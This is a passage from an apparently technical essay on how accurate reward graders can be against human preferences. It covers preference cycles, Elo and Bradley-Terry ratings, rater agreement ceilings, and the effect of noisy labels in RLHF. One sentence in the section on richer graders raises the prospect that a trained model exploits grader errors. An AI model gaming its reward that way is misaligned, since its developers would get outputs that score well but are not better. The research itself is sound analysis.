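Bertrand and colleagues give each item two numbers, which they interpret as strength and consistency. The log-odds for a pair equal the gap in strength multiplied by both items' consistencies. In the joke example, strengths of 4.4, 0 and −4.4 with consistencies of 0.046, 1 and 0.5 reproduce all three preferences. The joke has the greatest strength, but its consistency is so low that its comparisons are always close to even.

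They tried the method on more than 4.7 million online games between strong chess players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. For chess, the fitted numbers described a complete order once the data included only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft looked less ordered, even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess result would make sense if some of the apparent cycles were noise from pairs with few games, but restricting the data also changes which players remain.

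### Elo ratings depend on who meets whom

When gaps don't add up, the ratings depend on which pairs are compared. In the earlier example of three outputs, each 70% preference is worth 147 Elo points. If voters see only A against B and B against C, A ends up 294 points above C. If they see only A against C and B against C, A ends up 147 points above C and level with B. Collecting more votes on the same pairs wouldn't remove this difference.

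Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the log-odds gaps don't add up, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings, even if there are no cycles. Their proof uses schedules like the ones above, in which a single chain of comparisons connects any two players and the rating gap between them is the sum of the gaps along the chain. In the recipe example, a suitable schedule could put any of the three replies first.

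They also prove that if a fixed schedule links all players, directly or through others, there is exactly one set of ratings (apart from adding the same constant to every rating) at which no rating is expected to change. This set is also the Bradley-Terry fit to those comparisons. Ratings therefore tend to stay near one set of values even when preferences are cyclic, so a stable leaderboard isn't evidence that raters' preferences form an order.

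Tang and colleagues constructed an example in which Elo misranks players by a wide margin because of the schedule. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games, and both would beat player 5 in 99%. But player 3 meets only player 5, while player 2 meets players 1 and 4. The 99% win rate puts player 3 about 4.6 log-odds above player 5. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%, so player 2 is only 0.9 above player 5. Elo therefore rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for the two ratings didn't overlap, so the usual estimates of uncertainty wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

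Real schedules aren't random either. In the Chatbot Arena data, Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the strengths of the two models in a comparison, so strong models tended to be compared with other strong models.

### Why Elo still predicts well

The same study rejected Bradley-Terry on its eight datasets, usually by estimating scores from half of the data and checking whether they improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If Bradley-Terry were correct, they shouldn't. On the arena data, which has 1.49 million votes on 129 models, the test rejected Bradley-Terry only with a different extra feature (p = 0.001). A test with so many votes can detect departures too small to matter, and rejecting Bradley-Terry doesn't establish that there are cycles. Tang and colleagues point out that testing for cycles directly is difficult in most real datasets because most pairs of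 players have never met.

They also compared how well different methods predicted the next result. The vector version of Elo gives each player eight numbers and can represent cycles. The pairwise method predicts from the win rate in past games between the same two players. The table shows the average log loss for four of the datasets, where lower is better and always predicting a 50% chance scores 0.693.

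| Dataset | Elo | Vector Elo | Pairwise rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Hearthstone (card game) | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

The differences in loss in the arena are tiny. A calibrated forecaster who gave the favourite a 62.7% chance of winning every comparison would have the same loss as Elo, and one who gave it 62.4% would have the same loss as the pairwise method.

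Tang and colleagues divide the loss into the loss of the best version of the model chosen in hindsight and the extra loss from having to learn the model from the data. Richer models can lower the first part but raise the second. For 129 players, Elo learns 129 ratings, while the pairwise method learns 8,256 win rates. Tennis players in the data had only about 52 matches each, so the extra loss from learning dominated. In simulations with 100,000 games, Elo predicted well with 1,000 players, but richer models could predict better when there were only 100.

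In the arena data, even the best vector ratings chosen in hindsight hardly improved on the best Bradley-Terry scores. Each model had about 23,000 votes, so scarce data can't explain this result. Human preferences between whole language models therefore seem close to what a single score per model can represent.

Preferences between individual replies may be less orderly than arena win rates, because each win rate averages over many prompts. If the replies of three models formed a cycle in one direction on half the prompts and in the opposite direction on the rest, every model would win half its comparisons, and the leaderboard would show a three-way tie.

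### What richer features change

A grader can only rank outputs that its features distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* analyses how this limit interacts with preference cycles. It takes the lowest log loss possible for a model that knew every preference probability, and divides a grader's excess over that minimum into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different outputs as identical. The agreement cost comes from fitting a single score per output to preferences that such scores can't represent, including cycles.

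The paper illustrates the division with a cycle like the one in the recipe example. Suppose a grader's features can't distinguish A from C, so it has to predict 50% for that pair. Against B, A wins two-thirds of the time and C wins one-third, so the grader also predicts 50% when either one is compared with B. The excess loss is ln 2 − 0.637 = 0.057 per pair, all of it embedding loss. If we add a feature that separates A from C, the embedding loss disappears, but Bradley-Terry still fits equal scores and predicts 50% everywhere. The excess loss is still 0.057, but it is now all agreement cost.

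The researchers measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human comparisons of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. They varied how many dimensions of a text representation the grader could use. As the number grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that richer features can make a grader worse.

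However, adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss if each larger set of features contains the smaller one, because a grader can ignore the additions and keep its old scores. If the total loss rises, the cause must be imperfect fitting or a limit on the scores, and the paper's lower bound assumes such a limit. The division does show that better features eventually stop helping if the remaining loss comes from cycles or from gaps that don't add up.

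The agreement cost doesn't distinguish between those two causes, so a positive value doesn't measure how common cycles are. For the three ordered outputs with 70% preferences, it would be about 0.008 per pair, even though they contain no cycle.

### When cycles become nearly certain

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses to a prompt grows. There must be at least three raters, who each draw a strict ranking of all the responses independently from the Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight, and a rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each next choice from the remaining responses in the same way. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits however many responses there are.

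The simplest case, in which all rankings are equally likely, shows why cycles become common. Three raters can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways. The majorities form a cycle only if the raters hold the three rankings from the recipe example, or the three reversed rankings. The raters can hold each set in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or one in eighteen. A hundred responses contain 33 triples that share no responses, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)³³ ≈ 85%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%, and with 16 it is at least 25%.

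These cycles arise mostly because the panel of raters is small. Under the Luce model, the probability that a rater puts one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Across the whole population, the majority therefore prefers the response with the higher weight, so majority preferences never form a cycle. If the weights are all equal, the population splits evenly on every pair, and no grader can do better than 50%. With a fixed set of unequally weighted responses, adding raters makes the cycles disappear.

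The limits on the weights also contribute to cycles. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, 91% of raters prefer the strongest response to the weakest, however many others there are. A thousand responses within that range include many near-ties, and a few raters can easily produce a cycle among them by chance. A grader that reads both responses couldn't predict these chance cycles for a new panel either.

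The theorem therefore doesn't show that single scores lose much accuracy against new raters. True cycles arise only when groups of raters have different priorities, as in the recipe example. Liu and colleagues also simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle in the population. That figure would estimate the real frequency only if every mixture were equally likely, and there's no reason to expect that.

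### Graders that can represent cycles

A pairwise grader, which reads both outputs and returns p directly, can represent any set of preferences. But it needs 120 readings to compare all pairs among 16 replies, while a grader with single scores needs only 16. As a compromise, a grader can read each output once, give it a vector of scores, and compute the preference between two outputs from their vectors, as the General Preference Model of 2025 does.

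A grader can represent the recipe cycle with two numbers per reply, used as coordinates. The three replies are spaced evenly around a circle, and the log-odds for a pair depend on the signed area between the arrows from the centre to those two replies. Each reply then beats the next one around the circle, and a radius of about 0.89 gives a predicted preference of two-thirds for every pair. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a set of such points represents a complete cycle if the centre lies inside the shape the points form and a complete order if it lies outside.

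The gains depend on how cyclic the preferences are. In a purely cyclic artificial game, Bertrand and colleagues found that Elo's predictions of unseen match-ups had a mean squared error of 0.079, while the two-number method had almost none. In an even mixture of a cyclic and an ordered game, the two-number method's error was 0.034, barely better than Elo's 0.036. Using four numbers per player reduced the error to 0.0025. In games of pure noise, extra numbers led to more overfitting.

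Single scores can match every majority in a test with one pair per prompt. If a vector grader were more accurate on such a test, the improvement would have to come from another source, such as easier training, rather than from representing cycles in the test.

Even if a grader finds a true cycle, the developer still has no best reply to choose. In the recipe example, whichever reply the developer chooses, two-thirds of raters prefer one of the others. Nash learning, a method from Munos and colleagues, looks for a mixture of replies that no alternative beats more than half the time. In this example, the mixture gives each reply a third of the time.

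The main objection to richer graders is that they need more data. The tennis and StarCraft results support this objection, though the comparison is imperfect because a grader can also learn from similar outputs. Another possible objection is that richer graders leave more errors for a model to exploit. For 16 replies, a grader that gives each reply a single score can get 16 numbers wrong, while a pairwise grader can get 120 wrong. The studies of rating systems can't settle this second objection, since no model was trained against the ratings.

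### How often people's preferences form cycles

There is little direct evidence on cycles among human raters of text. Measuring them requires at least three outputs for the same prompt, with dozens of raters comparing every pair. Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt or one rater per pair. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study that found cyclic preferences in real data, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common they are. The human comparisons from MT-Bench are closer to a grader's task, but the loss of agreement measured on them also includes the effect of preference gaps that don't sum consistently and, if few people judged each pair, of cycles that arose by chance.

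Language models that act as judges are easier to test for cycles, because a researcher can cheaply have them compare every pair. Their cycles need to be counted separately from those of human raters. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same question has no sampling noise, so any cycle in its answers is real. But the cause may be a bias in the judge, such as favouring the reply it reads first, so a high rate of cycles wouldn't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

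Without good human data, we know only how large the loss could be. Suppose a test has three outputs per prompt, and one prompt in ten has a cycle as strong as the one in the recipe example. Single scores would then lower the ceiling by a tenth of 11.1 points, or 1.1 points. Cycles would have to be much more common than that to explain a large gap between a grader's accuracy and C.

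## Measured rater agreement and how close graders come

When two people compare the same two texts, they usually agree about seven times in ten. The labelers OpenAI hired for its summarization study agreed 72% of the time in 2020, and experts comparing long research reports agreed 71.4% of the time in 2026. A grader whose accuracy matches such a figure may still be able to improve by as much as eleven percentage points, so the human agreement rate is not necessarily the limit on a grader's accuracy.

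### Early measurements at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers on only 38% of positive-sentiment choices and 46% of Reddit-summary choices.

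These figures come from choices among four options, so the two-option formula doesn't apply. For a given ceiling C, agreement A is lowest when the remaining answers are split evenly among the other three options, so A ≥ C² + (1 − C)²/3. For A = 60%, the ceiling on predicting a researcher's choice is between 60% and 76%. The 38% and 46% measure agreement between researchers and labelers, so they give only a lower limit on the ceiling for predicting a labeler's choice. Someone who predicted labelers' choices by asking a researcher would be right that often, so the best grader must be right at least that often.

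Ziegler and colleagues also found that their labelers strongly favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the post, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick check on accuracy. A shared shortcut like this raises agreement without improving the labels.

For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Agreement between labelers and researchers averaged 73% over the training data. It ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model, and the easiest were between a model's summary and a person's. Researchers agreed with each other at similar rates, except on comparisons they had discussed, where they agreed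 about 95% of the time. The 95% figure can't be used in the formula, because people who have discussed a comparison no longer judge it independently.

Combining three labelers' answers raised agreement with researchers by five points, but discarding labels didn't help, because a label that is right more often than not still carries some information. The grader learned less from labels that the labelers had marked as less certain, but including them still improved it. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with others also brought no improvement.

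The most informative figures are in the study's appendix, which compares the larger grader (6.7 billion parameters) with the labelers. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so the grader couldn't succeed just by recognizing the better model.

| Source of both summaries | Two labelers agree | Grader agrees with a labeler | Labeler agrees with several others combined | Ceiling range from two-labeler agreement |
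|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, smaller supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.4% | 68.6–80.5% |
| Reddit, larger supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 70.8–82.2% |
| Reddit, model trained with the grader's scores | 60.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% | 60.4–72.8% |
| News articles, larger supervised model | 66.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% | 66.9–79.1% |

The grader agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did. All four differences in agreement are smaller than their standard errors, including the one for news articles, which the grader was not trained on.

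The grader had not reached the ceiling, though. The combined answer of several other labelers is one way to predict a labeler's choice, so the best possible grader must do at least as well, and the combined answer beat the actual grader in every row. The gaps are 3.6, 3.4, 3.7 and 8.0 points. Their precision-weighted average is 3.9 points, with a standard error of 1.9 if the reported errors are treated as independent. The evidence is only moderately strong, partly because labelers could be combined only on pairs that several of them had judged. It still suggests that a grader about as accurate as one labeler was about four points or more below what was possible.

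Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, gaining 3.9 points would take about twelve times the data or a model four to five times as large. The gains must eventually shrink, since accuracy can't pass the ceiling.

The table also shows why a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean a worse grader. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.3% when the summaries came from the model trained with the grader's scores, but labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%. The new pairs may have been closer in quality. The 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points, though, so the grader could also have gotten somewhat worse.

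### A bound on the wrong side

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeat the common mistake about agreement in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected 5,651 pairs of long reports, each pair answering the same research question. For each pair, three raters from a pool of 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, each picked the better report.

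The grader uses two language models. One writes a list of weighted criteria for the question, and the other scores both reports on each criterion. The grader picks the report with the higher weighted average. During training, the model that writes the criteria was rewarded when its criteria ranked the experts' choice first, with smaller rewards for format and general quality. The best version matched the experts' choice on 65.68% of the test pairs.

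The experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues call this a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels and conclude that ambiguous pairs, rather than limits of the model, cause most of the remaining errors. But the highest accuracy a model can reach against a single expert's labels could be anywhere from 71.4% to (1 + √0.428)/2 = 82.7%.

The test also labelled each pair by the majority vote of its experts, which is easier to predict than a single expert's answer. If p is the same distance from one-half on every pair, the favoured report gets 82.7% of the answers and wins a vote of three 92.1% of the time. If instead the experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 71.4%. These are the two extremes, so the ceiling for majority labels is between 71.4% and 92.1%.

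The grader was wrong on 34.3% of test pairs, and even a perfect grader would be wrong on between 7.9% and 28.6%. Unavoidable errors therefore make up between 23% and 83% of the total. The agreement rate doesn't establish that most errors come from ambiguous pairs, though that could be true.

A fourth expert from the same pool would match the majority of three between 71.4% and 77.5% of the time, depending on how difficulty varies between pairs, so 71.4% is the low end of the human benchmark. The grader is therefore 6 to 12 points behind an expert, with a standard error of 2 points from a test of about 565 pairs.

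Reporting the rubric grader's accuracy by level of expert agreement would largely settle whether ambiguity explains its errors. On the pairs where all three experts agreed, the best possible grader would match them at least 87% of the time, even if a quarter of the evenly split pairs had ended up unanimous by chance. If the rubric grader scored far below 87% on the unanimous pairs, ambiguity couldn't be the main explanation for its errors there.

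The reported agreement figures are also slightly inconsistent. With three raters and two options, agreement of 71.4% implies that all three agree on (3 × 0.714 − 1)/2 = 57.1% of pairs, but the study reports 57.8%. Rounding explains only about 0.1 points of the difference. Perhaps the two figures come from slightly different sets of ratings or different ways of averaging. The discrepancy hardly affects the ceiling, since starting from 57.8% gives agreement of 71.9% and a single-label ceiling between 71.9% and 83.1%.

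Agreement also varied by subject, from a kappa of 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. If each side won about half the time, these kappas correspond to agreement of 67% and 75%, and to single-label ceilings of 67–79% and 75–85%. Because the two ranges overlap, the ceiling could in principle be higher for the arts than for law, though the opposite is more likely.

### Judges that agree with people more than people do

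Some automated judges have already exceeded the level of agreement among human raters. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants in conversations with several speakers. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether each response met specific criteria, such as not revealing a birthday surprise to the person it was for. To check this judge, 11 people made the same pass-or-fail decisions on a sample of the responses.

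The judge agreed with a person on 82.6% of 869 decisions, while two people agreed with each other on 79.3% of 482. The same bounds apply because each decision had two options, even though nobody was comparing two outputs. They put the ceiling between 79.3% and 88.3%, so the judge could be nearly six points below it or, allowing for sampling error, already at it.

As in the simulations by Richie and colleagues, a judge can beat rater agreement without having better judgement than the raters. The judge's 3.3-point lead is also uncertain, with a standard error of at least 2.2, and Xiong and colleagues describe the judge as statistically indistinguishable from one more annotator. The people making the decisions could also read the judge's written evidence for each one, which would have raised their agreement with the judge if it swayed them.

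Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Judge's Verdict*, where people and 54 language models rated how well an answer matched a reference answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two people was 0.801, and the best models reached 0.813. The two-option bounds can't convert these values into a ceiling, because the scale has three levels and kappa isn't a rate of agreement.

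The researchers labelled four models "super-consistent" and suggested that they might be either more reliable than people or too simple in their judgements. But a judge can exceed human agreement just by avoiding random errors. The test was also fragile because it measured each model's distance from the human average in standard deviations calculated from only three pairs of people. The highest-scoring model, Mixtral-8x22B, may have been judging some of its own work, since it was one of the few models that wrote the answers under review.

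### Recent accuracy on human preferences

Most developers want to predict the choices of ordinary users, and votes from public chatbot arenas test this more directly. *DualEval* (2026) scored two graders, one proprietary and one public, on pairs of replies where a user had picked a winner.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary grader | Public grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
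| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| All, weighted by number of pairs | 891 | 75.3% | 61.9% |

Arena pairs usually have only one vote each, so the ceiling on grader accuracy cannot be calculated from rater agreement. However, the ceiling must be at least as high as the better grader's accuracy. Allowing for sampling error, it is probably at least 72% for these 891 pairs. For mathematics it is probably at least 81%, perhaps because users can check an answer before they vote.

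The comparison also shows that the public grader could improve a lot. Both graders were tested on the same pairs with the same noise, so noise can't explain the 13-point difference between them. Someone who tested only the public grader might have mistaken its 61.9% for the natural limit of a subjective task.

General-purpose models not trained on the relevant preferences often do worse than a small specialized grader. On the research reports, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, matched the experts on 59.9% of pairs when asked directly which report was better, and on 60.8% when it wrote its own criteria first. A fixed set of criteria written by people did no better than chance, at 48.8%. Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing systems, including six vision-language models prompted as judges, on images made for graphic design, and none exceeded 55% agreement with the panel of designers, compared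 with 61.1% for their own small grader.

The table below covers the studies in which people's answers set the standard.

| Year | Study | Task | Raters and ties | Rater agreement | Grader or judge | Single-label ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four texts | Researchers, one choice | About 60% | Not applicable | Non-binary: two-option formula doesn't apply |
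| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries | Trained labelers, one choice | 72% | 62–71% on three sets | 72–83.2% |
| 2025 | Qu and colleagues | Better of two travel routes, or neither | Travel experts, "neither" is an answer | 71.7% | 60.3% against majority of three | Non-binary: two-option formula doesn't apply |
| 2025 | Han and colleagues | Score of 0, 0.5 or 1 | Trained experts | Kappa 0.801 | Kappa up to 0.813 | Non-binary: two-option formula doesn't apply |
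| 2026 | Lv and colleagues | Better of two research reports | Experts, one choice | 71.4% | 65.7% against majority vote | 71.4–82.7% (majority of three: 71.4–92.1%) |
| 2026 | Zhu and colleagues | Better of two designs | Professional designers, no ties allowed | 74.1% with panel, not pairwise | 61.1% | Needs pairwise agreement |
| 2026 | Xiong and colleagues | Pass or fail on one criterion | Online workers, no ties | 79.3% | 82.6% | 79.3–88.3% |
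| 2026 | *DualEval* | Better of two chatbot replies | Site users, ties removed | No repeated votes | 75.3% and 61.9% | Probably at least 72% |

Agreement on two-way choices between texts was almost the same in 2026 as in 2020, even though experts with advanced degrees had replaced freelance labelers. The choice of pairs probably explains part of this, because pairs closer in quality reduce agreement while better raters increase it. Lv and colleagues discarded reports with obvious errors or poor organization and kept the two best for each question, since a grader learns little from an easy pair. As language models improve, the average pair is likely to get closer in the same way unless researchers deliberately include weaker outputs.

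The designers' 74.1%, the highest figure reported for any choice between two outputs, measures how often a designer sided with the panel's majority. If that majority includes the designer's own vote, 74.1% would mean that two designers agree on only 54% to 61% of pairs. That would be the lowest rate among the studies of two-way choices, and the grader's 61.1% would look considerably better.

Because *DualEval* excludes ties, its 75.3% is not directly comparable with the 65.7% for research reports, where experts had to choose between two strong candidates.

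### Errors that rater noise can't explain

Disagreement between raters does not limit a grader's accuracy when a program can check the answers. Programs can check much of *RewardBench 2*, as well as the mathematics, coding and science questions on which the best grader tested by Frick and colleagues in 2024 averaged 69%. Apart from any mistakes in the answer key, the other 31% were the grader's own errors. On a preference test where raters agree 60% of the time, 69% could be close to the highest achievable score. Averaging the two kinds of test into one score hides this difference.

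Researchers can also create pairs on which people hardly disagree. For *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) took computer-generated videos and damaged them in one controlled way at a time, for example by cutting a clip into six segments and shuffling them. The original is better by construction, so no rater has to label the pair. They made 1,000 pairs for each of eight kinds of damage and had people judge 45 pairs of each kind to confirm that the change was visible.

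| Change to the video | Best of nine graders | People |
|---|---|---|
| Segments shuffled | 60.8% | 100% |
| Frames held, so motion stutters | 71.6% | 93% |
| Motion regenerated between real frames | 84.7% | 100% |
| One detail of the prompt changed | 78.9% | 98% |
| Fewer steps of image refinement | 80.5% | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 76.3% | 98% |
| Weaker generator | 89.6% | 98% |
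| Weakest generator | 81.6% | 100% |

People chose the original in 347 of 360 comparisons, or 96.4%. VideoReward, the grader with the best average, scored 73.3%. The best grader came close to people only on reduced refinement, which people also found hard to see. When segments were shuffled, the damage was obvious to everyone, but the best grader did little better than chance.

The human scores are based on few judgements, so even 45 correct answers out of 45 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%. That is still more than 30 points above the best grader's accuracy on shuffled clips. Some of the graders' lowest scores are harder to interpret, because the benchmark counts a tie as an error and one grader, LiFT, scored 61% of pairs as ties. VideoReward rarely produced ties, and giving it more frames from each video raised its accuracy on shuffled clips only to 66.1%.

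Few generated videos have their segments in random order, so these results don't show how often the graders would be wrong on ordinary pairs. If frame order decided 2% of the pairs in a typical test, scoring 61% instead of 100% on them would lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. The nine graders' rankings on existing benchmarks did not correlate significantly with their rankings on shuffled clips.

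On some benchmarks, a grader can score well by recognizing a strong generator's style, even if it misses faults that any viewer would notice. On GenAI-Bench, Li and colleagues could predict 74.1% of the human preferences just from knowing which two generators had made the videos. Recognizing the generator doesn't help a developer who uses a grader to improve one generator, because the outputs being compared all come from the same source.

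The 2020 summarization grader had a similar weakness. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to make small edits that improved a summary, then asked other people which version was better. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time and the grader 82.8%, so the grader looks nearly as accurate as people. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, people preferred it about 76% of the time and the grader only 63% or 66% (the study reports both figures). When the edit made it longer, the grader preferred it 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. The grader's preference for length raised its score on the lengthened summaries and lowered it on the shortened ones.

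Training can remove some errors of this kind. Li and colleagues trained VideoReward further on pairs from a set of 160,000 built in the same way as the test, without collecting new human preferences. Its accuracy on VBench-2.0, an existing benchmark that compares independently generated videos, rose from 56.3% to 63.5%, so it must have been at least seven points below that benchmark's ceiling before the extra training.

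## Which rater errors a grader can average away

A grader learns from many people's answers on similar pairs, so it can be right more often than any one of them. This works only if their mistakes are largely independent. When most raters make the same mistake, the grader learns it, and more answers reinforce it. Averaging also hides differences in what raters like.

### How independent errors cancel

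Suppose one output in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks the worse one 40% of the time. If 65 pairs look alike to a grader, there is about a 95% chance that most of their 65 labels are correct. Raters who are right on 60% of such pairs can therefore train a grader that is right on about 95% of them.

In practice, a grader combines many features that each predict the better output only weakly. For example, the more detailed output might be better in 60% of pairs. If a label for the more detailed output counts as +1 and a label for the other as −1, error-free labels average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If raters err 20% of the time, they choose the more detailed output in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs, and the average falls to 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12.

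In general, an error rate of e multiplies the average by 1 − 2e. Errors barely change the random variation in a single label, and the variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. It therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to make up for the smaller average. The last column of the table shows how many labels put the average three standard errors above zero.

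| Rater error rate | 1/(1 − 2e)² | Labels for the more detailed output | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 60% | 216 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 58% | 343 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 56% | 616 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 54% | 1,397 |
| 40% | 25 | 52% | 5,616 |

A cleverer method can't avoid the need for more labels. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a lower bound on the number of independent labels any method needs to tell which of two outputs is better. For a 5% risk of error, the bound is 20 labels when raters err 40% of the time and 81 when they err 45% of the time, the same fourfold increase that the formula gives.

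The calculation assumes that raters are right more than half the time on every kind of pair the grader can recognize, though they can err more on some kinds than on others. It also assumes that their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that adding labels removes noise only if each label is a sample of the same stable preference. Finally, the grader must treat the right pairs as similar and must not memorize individual labels, since it would then reproduce the raters' mistakes.

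For training, new pairs are usually a better use of a labelling budget than repeated ratings. If raters err 20% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is wrong 10.4% of the time, which cuts the number of pairs needed from 2.8 to 1.6 times the number needed with error-free labels. But each pair now takes three labels, so the total number of labels rises from 2.8 to 4.8 times the error-free number. Estimating the ceiling still requires repeated ratings.

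### Experiments with wrong labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped some of the labels in four preference datasets and trained graders of up to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30% of the labels flipped, the graders kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The paper concludes that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped, but these figures are less reassuring than that, because guessing already scores 50%. A grader that kept 90% of a best accuracy of 70% would fall to 63% and lose about a third of its advantage over guessing.

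By the formula, flipping 30% of labels should do as much damage as discarding 84% of them (1 − 1/6.25). This holds no matter how many errors the labels already contained, because each source of error multiplies the signal by its own factor.

Discarding most of the data lowers accuracy by only a few points, because graders improve slowly with more of it. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of replies, Shen and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 2.4 to 4.7 points with each doubling of the data. Reducing the data by a factor of 6.25 removes 2.6 doublings, so the predicted loss is roughly 6 to 12 points. The actual loss was 6% to 15% of the best accuracy, or 4 to 11 points for a grader that peaks at 75%. Much of the apparent robustness to noise may therefore reflect how little graders gain from extra labels.

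Flipped labels also moved the graders' predictions towards 50%. Bradley-Terry training should have this effect, because flipped labels, like raters' own slips, pull every preference towards an even split without changing the best choice.

On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, flipping 30% of the labels improved the grader's calibration, cutting the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086. The original grader was presumably overconfident, and the noise offset that. Dividing all its score gaps by a constant would also have lowered its confidence, without reducing its accuracy.

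Real raters make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones. Sun and colleagues simulated this by treating an existing grader's scores as the truth and making their artificial raters less reliable when two scores were close. Depending on the raters' skill, 5% to 38% of the 40,000 labels were wrong. The researchers then had each trained grader pick the best of 500 replies and measured the quality of its picks.

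Bradley-Terry graders did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As errors increased, their performance fell more than that of classifiers, which look at one reply at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. This is surprising because the simulated raters' choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula. A correct model of the noise doesn't guarantee the best grader when labels are limited. The simulation left out shared bias, since the simulated raters were always more likely to be right than wrong.

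The error rate depends on the replies as well as the raters. In an example from the same study, either making raters twice as sensitive to differences in quality or doubling the spread of quality among the replies raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Comparing replies to different prompts can widen the spread, and it improved the simulated graders, especially when replies to the same prompt were similar. But a person may find it meaningless to compare a poem with tax advice, which an artificial rater can do by looking up two scores.

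Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether developers should train graders on pairs that raters agree about. They used pairs from OpenAI's summarization data that several people had judged, with votes ranging from 22–0 to 11–11. They trained graders on four sets of 2,000 pairs: one with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a spread of agreement, and one selected at random.

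The grader trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out pairs, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate. The formula explains the poor result. If 55% of raters prefer one summary, 45% of labels go against the majority, and 2,000 labels with that error rate are about as informative as 20 error-free ones.

Training on high-agreement pairs wasn't best overall, perhaps because a grader learns only superficial differences from obvious pairs. Training on pairs with a spread of agreement levels gave the highest correlation with experts' ratings of relevance (0.74, against 0.51 for high agreement), while high agreement did best on factual consistency (0.75, against 0.35). The advantage of a deliberate spread over random selection is less certain, because the random set had a similar mix of agreement levels. The original summarization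 researchers had also found that discarding labels didn't help.

### When raters want different things

Zhang and colleagues measured how often raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each MultiPref pair had four raters. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

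A small group of raters can disagree on a pair even when most raters favour the same output. In the hundred-pair example, four raters would not all agree on 52% of the pairs, although raters overall are evenly split on only 20%. On the pairs where 95% of raters favour the same output, four raters would still disagree 19% of the time.

Differences over length were the most common cause in the researchers' hand-coded samples, but far from the only one. The columns add up to more than 100% because causes could overlap.

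| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
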